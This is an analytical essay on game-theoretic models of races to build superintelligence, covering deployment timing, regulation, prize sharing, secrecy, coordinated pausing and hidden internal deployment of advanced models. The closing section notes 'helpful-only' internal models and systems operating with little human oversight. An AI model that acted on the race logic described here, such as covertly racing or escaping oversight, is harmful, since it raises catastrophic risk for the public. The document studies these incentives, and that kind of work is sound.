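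In his model, two developers are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is aligned and its owner receives a prize V, and with probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs both developers D. If the loser gets no part of the prize, the developers' expected payoffs are:

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the one that deploys;
- −(1 − π)D for the other.

A developer faces the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, whether it or its rival deploys first, so this loss doesn't affect which option is better. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do so whenever V is greater than I/π. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a developer does better by deploying first even though its expected payoff is negative.

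| With I = 10 and π = 0.8 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying beats letting the rival deploy if V is above | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Deploying has a positive expected payoff if V is above | 37.5 | 262.5 |

If the prize V is 30 and the harm from a disaster D is 100, a developer that deploys expects a payoff of 24 − 20 − 10 = −6. If its rival deploys instead, it expects −20, so it deploys even though it expects a loss. Making the disaster ten times worse widens the range of prizes for which a developer deploys at an expected loss.

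Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch a first strike may avoid a nuclear war, so the prospect of greater destruction gives it more reason to hold back. In his AGI race, holding back offers no protection because the rival deploys anyway.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Tan compares deploying with watching a rival deploy an equally dangerous system, and leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety improves. In RAND's prisoner's-dilemma model, he says, developers choose before the race begins, and restraint becomes stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's gain. He argues that his own model fits a race already under way. It shows why fear of disaster might not stop a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but it can't show how often developers are in that position or mistakenly believe they are.

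A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's 70 percent. If D is 100, deploying first seems to reduce the expected loss from disaster by 10, which is enough to justify deployment even if the prize is worth nothing. If D is 1,000, the reduction seems to be 100. The developers that most fear a catastrophe could therefore be among the quickest to deploy, if they also trust themselves more than their rivals.

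Tan doubts the common hope that a small AI disaster would frighten developers into slowing down, because such a warning would make them think D was larger, and D has no effect on the decision to deploy first. But under his own equations, an accident could deter developers if it also showed them that systems are less likely to be aligned than they had believed. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example, the prize needed to justify deploying first would double from 12.5 to 25. Tan does accept that an accident could help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

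### When regulation helps

Governments might require safer development after an accident, but that would not always make developers better off. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that either follow safety procedures or ignore them to move faster and risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The developers in the model copy whichever approach is doing better.

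In this example, the race is short, the final prize far exceeds any earnings along the way, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe developers share the prize, and two unsafe developers also share it but finish sooner. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize unless it suffers a setback. The table gives each developer's expected payoff per unit of time, as a share of the prize.

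| Risk of a setback | Each, if both are safe | Each, if both are unsafe | Unsafe one, against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

At 60 percent risk, two safe developers each do better than two unsafe ones, but a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one. In a population with equal numbers of each, unsafe developers average 0.45 and safe ones 0.25, so others copy the unsafe ones. Eventually nearly everyone is unsafe and worse off, and enforcing safety would help them all.

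With these speeds, that dilemma arises when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers learn to be safe without regulation. Below 33 percent, developers in the model do better by being unsafe, because finishing sooner more than makes up for the occasional setback, and enforcing safety would leave them worse off. In general, the boundaries are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), where *v* is the speed of an unsafe developer compared with a safe one. If cutting corners doubled a developer's speed, the boundaries would be 50 and 83 percent.

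These boundaries are a poor guide to regulating superintelligence. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average gains, and an unsafe developer that suffers a setback loses only what it has earned. They get the same results when the competitors share the setback, but a catastrophe could also harm billions of people outside the race. A 30 percent risk of that would be far too high, even though it would be acceptable under the model.

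The length of the race also matters. At 60 percent risk, unsafe developers take over a short race, but safe ones do better in a long race where regular earnings matter more than the final prize. Companies that expect superintelligence within a year or two may therefore be more tempted to cut corners than companies that expect decades of ordinary business first.

### Charging for danger or sharing the prize

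Tan suggests changing the payoffs by penalizing the developer that deploys for the danger it creates, or by giving the loser part of the prize. If each of the two developers would lose 100 in a disaster, he calculates that a developer should face an extra penalty of 200 for causing one, so that it takes the harm to both into account. With the earlier numbers, this raises the prize needed to justify deploying first from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two developers together.

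Nobody could collect such a penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers hand over money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In the example, a guaranteed loss of 40 has the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. But Tan accepts that no developer could provide enough collateral to cover an existential risk, and expects smaller sums to be more useful against disasters that people would survive.

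Alternatively, the loser could receive 40 percent of the prize. The winner would then get only 20 percentage points more than the loser, so the prize needed to justify deploying first would also rise to 62.5. If D were 1,000, the loser would need about 49 percent.

The best-known proposal for sharing the prize is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. AI developers would promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong's model. The losers do not receive the money, but they may prefer that it go to good causes rather than stay with a rival. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

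Bova and colleagues use a number *d* to represent how much a company dislikes donating the prize. It is 0 if donating is as good as keeping the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. If companies pledge to donate a share τ of the prize, they behave as though their enmity were e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd) instead of e.

In the two-team example with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, complete safety requires this figure to be no higher than 0.75. If d is 0.4, a 36 percent pledge is enough. It removes the 25 percent risk and raises each team's expected payoff from 0.375 to about 0.54, so both should want to join. With five teams, the pledge must be about 80 percent, but it raises each team's expected payoff from 0.06 to about 0.52. This agrees with Bova and colleagues' finding that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

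The clause works only if companies value the causes. If d is 0.8, two teams need to pledge 62.5 percent to reach complete safety, and each team's expected payoff falls to about 0.31, so they would be better off without the clause. If d is 1, no pledge has any effect.

A company could also stay out and benefit from its rivals' pledges. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only after every competitor has signed. Enforcing the clause is harder because, as O'Keefe and colleagues noted, a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The promise is therefore least reliable when the winner gains the most power, which is also when sharing the prize would matter most. It is also less clear how a company would donate a decisive strategic advantage than how it would donate money.

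### If safety costs less speed

In all these models, being safer means being slower in some way. That is plausible for a test that delays a release by a month. It is probably less plausible for work that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably, since this may also make the system a better product and research assistant.

Suppose that dropping every precaution gives a team in Armstrong's model half a point instead of a full point. The gain from a small cut in safety halves, and the equilibrium safety level becomes s = 2μ/(en). With μ = 1.5 and e = 1, two teams are now completely safe, and the risk with five falls from 70 to 40 percent. Extra competitors still increase the danger, but more teams can compete before any of them reduces safety. If precautions don't slow a team down, every team chooses complete safety however many rivals it has.

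Tan's argument can hold without this trade-off. If some risk remains that no precaution can remove, both developers still bear it, and it still cancels out when each compares deploying with letting the other deploy. But without the trade-off, hurrying adds no further risk.

Competition need not reduce safety, even when safety slows development. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* begins with two players with equal resources, which they divide between safety and capability, and they end up in a race to the bottom on safety. The post attributes this result to unrealistic assumptions. With some of them removed, it reaches the milder conclusion that a player's incentive to cut safety depends partly on how much it would lose if its rival won. Armstrong's formula also allows safe competition, because teams choose complete safety whenever μ is at least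 en, even though it slows them down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a study of a common speed rule, shows that slower development can add risk by leaving a dangerous system in use for longer.

### If more than one company can do well

The models' most alarming results weaken when the losers of the race can also do well. In Armstrong's model, enmity of 0.2 means a rival's safe success is worth 80 percent as much to a team as its own. At that level of enmity, with μ = 1.5, as many as seven teams would be completely safe. In Tan's model, no one has a reason to deploy first if the prize is shared equally.

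*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead companies to deploy AI too early when there is a first-mover advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But competition can also lead to too little deployment, if each company waits for its rivals to take the risk of experimenting so that it can learn from the results. In both cases, the companies' joint profits are lower than they could be.

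However, companies may race even if there won't be a single winner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that both earn money continuously, with no end point. Each company's profits rise as its own AI improves and fall as its rival's AI improves. If disaster is unlikely enough, both still develop AI as fast as they can.

### If developers can change course

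Fudenberg and Koh also model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, rather than choosing only once, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both companies' profits for good.

The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate of disaster per unit of time. Suppose a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it develops AI at full speed, its rival's full-speed development reduces that rate by 1, and safety research moves at half the full speed of AI development. If both companies slow to the speed of safety research, each loses 1 from its own growth and regains 0.5 because its rival has also slowed. If only one slows, it loses 1 and regains nothing.

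| Hazard of racing | What the companies can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing, or pacing development to match safety |
| Above 1 | Pacing; racing regardless of what happens is no longer stable |

When the hazard rises over time, these thresholds apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. If the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the companies have a coordination problem like the stag hunt. In one example, it is 0.9 and one company has a small lead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and then both pace themselves, the danger disappears. But if the rival keeps racing, the leader gets a payoff of 0.340 by slowing temporarily and 0.345 by racing throughout, so it won't slow down for a rival it expects to keep racing.

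Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Tan argues that it doesn't. The leader in their model can reduce the danger by pausing, because its own AI is furthest ahead of safety research, but in Tan's model a developer that holds back changes nothing. Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely a disaster is, while Tan varies how bad it would be. However, Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would also be easier to sustain if companies cared about harm to society as well as their own profits. Tan's claim that the size of a disaster is irrelevant therefore doesn't hold in general once developers can influence whether it happens.

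A race to the bottom is still a danger. When the hazard is low, the companies race, and because they count only their own lost profits, the risk they accept could still be unacceptable to the public. When the hazard is in the middle range, they may keep racing even though both would prefer to slow down.

Being able to respond to a rival does not always make a race safer. Han and colleagues' model includes developers that begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. In a short race with a large final prize, adding these developers does not change the conditions under which safe development prevails.

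A developer that can respond to its rivals must expect them to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which reduces the advantage a developer can hope to gain and increases the danger. Both this argument and the case for pacing depend on developers finding out what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each company can see the other's capability at every moment.

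## What rivals know about each other

Companies racing to build superintelligence can study each other's released models, but they have to guess what their rivals are still working on. Knowing more could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether they can react to what they learn. If each company makes a single choice about how careful to be, knowing more about a rival often makes it less careful. If companies can keep adjusting their speed, secrecy makes it harder for them to hold back together, because each could race ahead for a while before the others noticed.

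### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues make the case for ignorance by varying what the teams in their model know. A team's score is still its capability minus its safety level. In the earlier two-team example (μ = 1.5, e = 1), neither team knew its own capability or its rival's. Both chose a safety level of 0.75, which gave a 25 percent risk of disaster.

Now let each team learn its own capability *x*, but not its rival's. A weak team wins only if its rival is weaker still, so its carelessness rarely matters and it cuts safety heavily. A strong team will probably win anyway and can afford more care. In equilibrium each team chooses

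s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

For two teams with e = 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses only 0.75, and every other team is less careful than it would have been if it had known nothing.

This happens because strong teams give up more of their score for safety, which brings the scores closer together. Scores now lie between 0 and 0.75, half the previous range, so a small cut in safety is twice as likely to put a team ahead. A team with a capability of 0.75 has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.013 instead of 0.0067. It keeps cutting until its safety level reaches 0.375, half its capability, where the gain from a better chance of winning and the loss from a less safe win are both 0.005. The winner's average capability is 1, so its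 average safety level is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent.

If both teams know both capabilities, their choices depend on the gap between those capabilities, Δ. When the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The follower's payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The follower therefore lets the leader win only if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

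At e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.2. If it chose 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. The follower would prefer a roughly 30 percent chance of building a safe AI itself to a success by the leader, which it considers worthless. A leader that is a full point ahead can be completely safe, because the follower could not catch it even with no precautions. A close rival is dangerous when both sides can see how close it is, because the leader knows that the follower would be tempted to overtake it if it were more cautious.

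| What the two teams know | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | none |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

The last two rows have similar averages, but the risk is spread very differently across races. With e = 1 and both capabilities public, 11 percent of races have a gap of at least one point and are completely safe, while 25 percent have a gap below 0.2 and a risk above 80 percent. When teams know only their own capability, the risk never falls below 25 percent, but it exceeds 80 percent in only 7 percent of races. Making capabilities public lowers the risk if one team is clearly ahead and raises it if the race is close. At e = 0.5, a gap of half a point is enough for complete safety, and 44 percent of races have a gap at least that large, which is why public information is slightly safer than private information in the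 right-hand column.

The difference grows when capability matters more than skipping precautions. At μ = 5 and e = 1, two teams face no risk if neither knows any team's capability, 5 percent if each knows only its own, and 19 percent if each knows both. A careless winner is likely only when both teams are weak if capabilities are private, but if they are public, the teams only have to be close in capability.

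Adding competitors usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, at μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, because the best of five teams is seldom weak. If all capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent, because the best two of five teams tend to be close in capability.

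Complete ignorance is the safest case in the model, but companies that constantly test their own systems can hardly remain ignorant of their own capability. Realistically, they can choose only between knowing their own capability and knowing everyone's, and at μ = 1.5 the risks in those two cases differ by only two or three percentage points. Armstrong's model therefore supports secrecy only weakly, unless capability matters much more than skipping precautions.

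### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong's model, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes this assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. It adds a number *m*, called decisiveness, that sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is *k* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)). A lead of 0.2 gives it a 55 percent chance if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. Armstrong's model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

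Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high, above 6 in their main illustration. As m falls, luck matters more and states gain less by cutting safety, especially in close races. If two states are level, an extra 0.01 of performance raises a state's chance of winning by 5 percentage points when m is 20, but by half a point when m is 2. States that can see they are level therefore become much more careful as m falls. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour less, because they are less often in so close a contest. Whatever the value of m, the race is never safer when states know their own capability than when they know nothing about anyone's.

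Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. This makes it hard to say what AI companies should disclose. Publishing capabilities might make companies less reckless if superintelligence depends on an idea nobody has had yet, but it could make companies in a close race more reckless if superintelligence mainly requires more computing power and known methods. Companies might not find out which is true until late in the race.

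Both models also begin with the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues later let the loser's precautions count too, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests. Each side then bears the full burden of its precautions but controls only part of the risk, so both become less careful. In the earlier example with two ignorant teams, the risk rises from 25 percent to 44 percent if the loser's precautions account for a quarter of overall safety.

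A wide gap may not be as safe as Armstrong's formula suggests. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a state that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford's work a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A plausible reason is that a state that dreads losing may gamble on an unsafe system when it has no other way to win.

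### The cost of misjudging a rival

A leader can also be confident but wrong about the size of its lead. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is 0.9 ahead. If it knows this, it chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the risk is 10 percent. If it believes it is only 0.1 ahead, it chooses 0.1 and the risk is 90 percent, although it would have won either way.

The opposite mistake, underestimating rivals, could make the leader lose. A leader that is 0.1 ahead but believes it is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.9. A follower that realised this could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which carries a risk of a little over 20 percent. A developer that fears losing may therefore prefer to overestimate its rivals, even though that error is more dangerous for everyone else.

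Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American effort to build one during the Second World War. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Scientists found the disaster improbable, but Teller and some of his colleagues remained uneasy until after the first test explosion, Trinity, in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to press on partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Germany never built a bomb. In 1947, *Newsweek* published a remark in which Albert Einstein regretted his part in starting the American project and said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

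Einstein's remark supports the view that a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race. A mistaken belief about Germany does not explain the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. By then the United States had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan, so better intelligence about Germany might not have stopped the project.

Secrecy in nuclear physics also increased as success began to seem more likely. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when its bombs would be ready, and it then increased funding sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a response to rising decisiveness. But the United States had also entered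 the war in December 1941, which would have been reason enough to hurry and keep secrets.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was another overestimate, and the Soviet Union encouraged it. In October 1957 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", though he later acknowledged that he had been bluffing. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, when the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

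Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the rapid American missile build-up on the false estimate. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that the estimate was wrong. Plans and budgets based on the estimate may have outlasted it, or the government may have wanted the missiles anyway. The episode is evidence that fear of a rival can increase spending, but weaker evidence that it leads people to neglect safety.

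Accurate information can speed up a race too. Before October 1957, the United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed low priority in the American one. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, changed his mind. The United States launched its own satellite four months later, which suggests that the two sides had been close. By contrast, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a similar race. These examples fit the public and private cases well, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and South Africa's rivals may have been unable to race even if they had known.

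### How hidden progress undermines restraint

Secrecy does more harm when companies are already trying to slow down together. The model of racing and pacing by Fudenberg and Koh shows why. Let *g* be the speed of safety research, on a scale where a company developing AI at full speed moves at 1. A company's profits are exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Here α measures how fast its own progress increases its profits, and β how fast its rival's progress reduces them.

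The two thresholds for the effective hazard are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1, as in the earlier example. When the effective hazard is between the two thresholds, the companies may settle on either racing or pacing.

Suppose two companies are level with safety research and face a constant hazard of 0.9 if either gets ahead of it. They discount future profits at a rate of 3. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 without any danger, so keeping pace is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard acts as an additional discount, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.345. Each company therefore prefers that both keep pace. If each can see what the other is doing, neither gains by breaking away, because its rival would start racing at once and both would end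 up with 0.345.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, *L*. A company's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys the resulting system, and only then does the system bring in profits and create danger. If one company secretly starts racing, its rival keeps pacing for L units of time before it finds out. The rival then races too, but by that point the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, and it keeps this lead for as long as the race lasts. In the example, cheating is worth

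B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × exp(−2.4L).

The expected value of the cheater's profits declines at a rate of 2.4 while the rival is still pacing and 2.9 once the rival joins the race. Both rates account for growth, discounting and the hazard.

| Deployment lag | Value of secretly racing | Value of continuing to pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
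| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |
| Rival never finds out | 0.417 | 0.400 |

Both companies can therefore keep pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 time units. A company that raced secretly for that long would have a lead of 0.3, and its profits during the race that followed would be about 36 percent higher than if both had started racing at the same time. The time unit has no fixed length, so 0.61 cannot be converted into months.

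In this example, a company that cheated by racing would gain only about 4 percent, even if its rival never found out. A fairly small penalty could therefore keep both companies pacing, as long as someone eventually discovered the cheating and could enforce the penalty.

Transparency matters most at intermediate levels of danger. With the other numbers unchanged, the longest tolerable lag is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 1.5 at 0.99. At a hazard of 1 or more, companies can keep pacing whatever the lag, because racing in secret would not benefit them even if the rival never noticed. Below 0.5, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Faster safety research can make up for poor transparency. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper threshold falls from 1 to 0.8, so companies facing a hazard of 0.9 can keep pacing however long the lag.

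Openness does not guarantee restraint, because at every deployment lag joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium, in which no company gains by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden system does nothing until its developer deploys it. A real company could use the system to speed up its own research, which would make cheating more rewarding and shorten the tolerable lag. If the hidden system could cause a disaster before release, the danger would start sooner, and a company that knew this would have less reason to cheat.

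### What companies need to see

In Armstrong's model, a team that learns its rival is close can only become less careful, because the race ends with that decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can punish a rival that speeds up, and the prospect of punishment restrains both companies. Not knowing a rival's progress can therefore make teams more careful when nobody has time to respond, but it weakens restraint that depends on the threat of punishment.

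Knowing more about each other could make the same companies more careful early in the race and less careful near its end. While superintelligence is still years away, a company that breaks an informal agreement with its rival risks a long race, and prompt news of its behaviour protects everyone. If both companies think they are weeks from finishing, the threat of a long race does little to deter them, and news that they are level might encourage both to skip their last tests.

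To deter cheating, a company needs to know whether its rival is keeping to an agreed limit, but not how strong the rival is below that limit. An inspector may be able to confirm that both are complying without revealing the gap between them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag between internal progress and public knowledge of it. Armstrong's result is a reason to have the evaluators report compliance instead of publishing every measurement.

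### Stopping without knowing whether the rival will follow

The first company to stop development completely has to rely on its rival noticing and doing the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two companies that race until each decides to stop for good. In the model, further development creates the danger, so the danger ends once both companies have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have already built.

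If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either can stop first and trust the other to follow. If the news is delayed, both may go past that level. In one example, racing forever is worth 1.18 to each company, while stopping together is worth 10. A company that stops without its rival ever finding out gets only 0.74, because the rival keeps increasing both its lead and the danger.

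In the example, the hazard rate of disaster is 1 per unit of time. If news that one company has stopped takes more than 15 units on average to reach its rival, both can be stuck racing until disaster, even though stopping together is worth more than eight times as much. With an average delay of 15 units, the rival would learn of the stop before a disaster only about once in 16 times, so stopping first offers little protection. With faster news, both companies eventually stop, but each would still prefer the other to stop first. While they wait, they go past the safe stopping point, by less when the news is faster.

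This result depends on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only keeps the risk from rising further. Companies that already face a high risk then have less future profit to protect and may race for longer.

The model also allows each company to suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on how likely each company thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

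| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | A company can gain by stopping first, so endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

These thresholds are low because, in the example, stopping together is much better than racing. If it were only slightly better, companies would need far more trust. Even above 17 percent, two willing companies are not certain to stop. If the odds that a rival is willing to stop are twice the odds at that threshold, the probability that they race forever could still be as high as 25 percent.

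Faster news can also make matters worse. Suppose each company thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news that one has stopped takes an average of three units of time to reach the other, two willing companies can both stop at an agreed time. Neither is tempted to wait and see whether the other has stopped, because that would mean racing for too long. If the delay falls to one unit, the wait is short enough to be worthwhile, so each waits for the other and the race continues until disaster. At half a unit, the news travels fast enough for a company to gain by stopping first, so it is no longer certain that both will keep racing.

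A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop on a fixed date. The companies would need either news fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile or more trust in each other. Monitoring is also easier in the model than it would really be, because news that a rival has stopped is always true. A real company could announce that it had stopped and continue in secret.

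## How a developer could keep a powerful system secret

A developer whose laboratories and ambitions are public can still keep a lead secret by selling one model while its researchers use a better one. Rivals may then judge the developer by the model on sale. Leading AI companies already normally use models for their own work before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, which is called internal deployment. This produces a hidden lead if the developer keeps improving the model and outsiders don't learn how good it has become.

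### How a hidden lead builds up

Keeping a system secret need not look unusual at first, because companies routinely test new models before releasing them. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). During such a period, a developer can use the model for the company's own research.

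A developer's internal model may be more useful than the version customers eventually get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's code, modify experiments and start training runs. Customers want a product that behaves the same from week to week, but staff can retrain an internal system as often as they like, so it can improve a great deal without a release that would alert outsiders.

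In this example, which uses invented numbers, companies A and B are level when A finishes a model that doubles the speed of its research. A keeps the model secret and, three months later, finishes a better one that triples its original research speed. B's research speed stays the same throughout. The table shows progress since A finished the first model, measured in months of work at the original speed.

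| Time since the first model | A's progress | B's progress | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 15 | 6 | 9 |

Developer A sells its old model throughout, so developer B believes the two are equally advanced. If A had sold each new model as soon as it was ready, and B had gained half as much from them as A did, B would have worked at 1.5 times and then twice the original speed. It would have made 10.5 months of progress, and A's lead would be 4.5 months instead of 9.

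A could lose that advantage by keeping the secret from its own staff. If it let only some researchers use the models, and gained half as much as a result, A would also make 10.5 months of progress. Its lead over B would be 4.5 months, the same as if it had sold the models openly.

A hidden lead that grows this fast would also shorten the deployment lag that an agreement to go slowly could survive.

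### Why hide a model, and why sell it

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could contribute meaningfully to building frontier models. Competition was the most common reason participants gave for keeping such systems internal. In 12 interviews, participants said a public model would also speed up rivals' work. In 10, they cited limited computing power, since chips serving customers cannot also run experiments. A former researcher at a frontier company estimated that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If customers would pay $200,000 for the same computing, using it for research would be worth five times as much as selling it.

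Participants raised security in six interviews. Rivals can copy a public model's abilities by training on its outputs, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this. A developer can prevent it by releasing nothing, although a spy could still steal the model itself. A developer might also stay silent because releasing the model could help criminals or because safety testing has not finished. Outsiders could not tell from the silence alone whether the developer was being cautious or trying to win.

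A company may also stay silent because it fears the public's reaction. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a company may attract scrutiny if it reveals that its models work with little human oversight. One participant in the interviews expected the FBI to raid a company that kept a research-capable model to itself. Field and colleagues count government intervention among the reasons such models would become public, but a company that feared a raid might try harder to hide its model.

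The main pressure to release is money, which came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because AI companies need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see growing revenue. Prestige matters too, and some participants expected a culture of boasting to lead companies to reveal new abilities. A company that hides its best work also has less to show the researchers it wants to hire, which was one reason OpenAI's founders gave for openness in 2016. In four interviews, participants argued that customers who know their own fields can find valuable uses for a model that an AI company would miss.

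A company can avoid much of this conflict by distilling its best model into a smaller one and selling that. The smaller model brings in revenue, costs less to run and gives rivals less to copy. This makes hiding only the best model more plausible than appearing to have no product.

### What AI researchers expected

Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. The paper also reports a higher figure: 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. The ten who expected internal use and the six with mixed answers add up to only 16, so the two figures must come from different questions or different readings of the interviews.

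These figures can't be generalized to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 86 percent did not take part. They recruited seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The sample therefore probably over-represents people who already took the idea seriously, even though the interviewers also looked for dissenters. Only seven participants worked at a frontier company at the time. Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one author developed the other themes, which no second person checked.

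Even with a random sample of 20, the margin of error around "half" would be about 22 percentage points either way. The participants' reasons are more informative than the count, especially since the interviews took place before the events of 2026.

### The gap between internal and public models in 2026

Much of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from assessors to whom the companies have given access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's summary of the findings, *Progress Report* (2026), the models could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth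 or anticipating an opponent.

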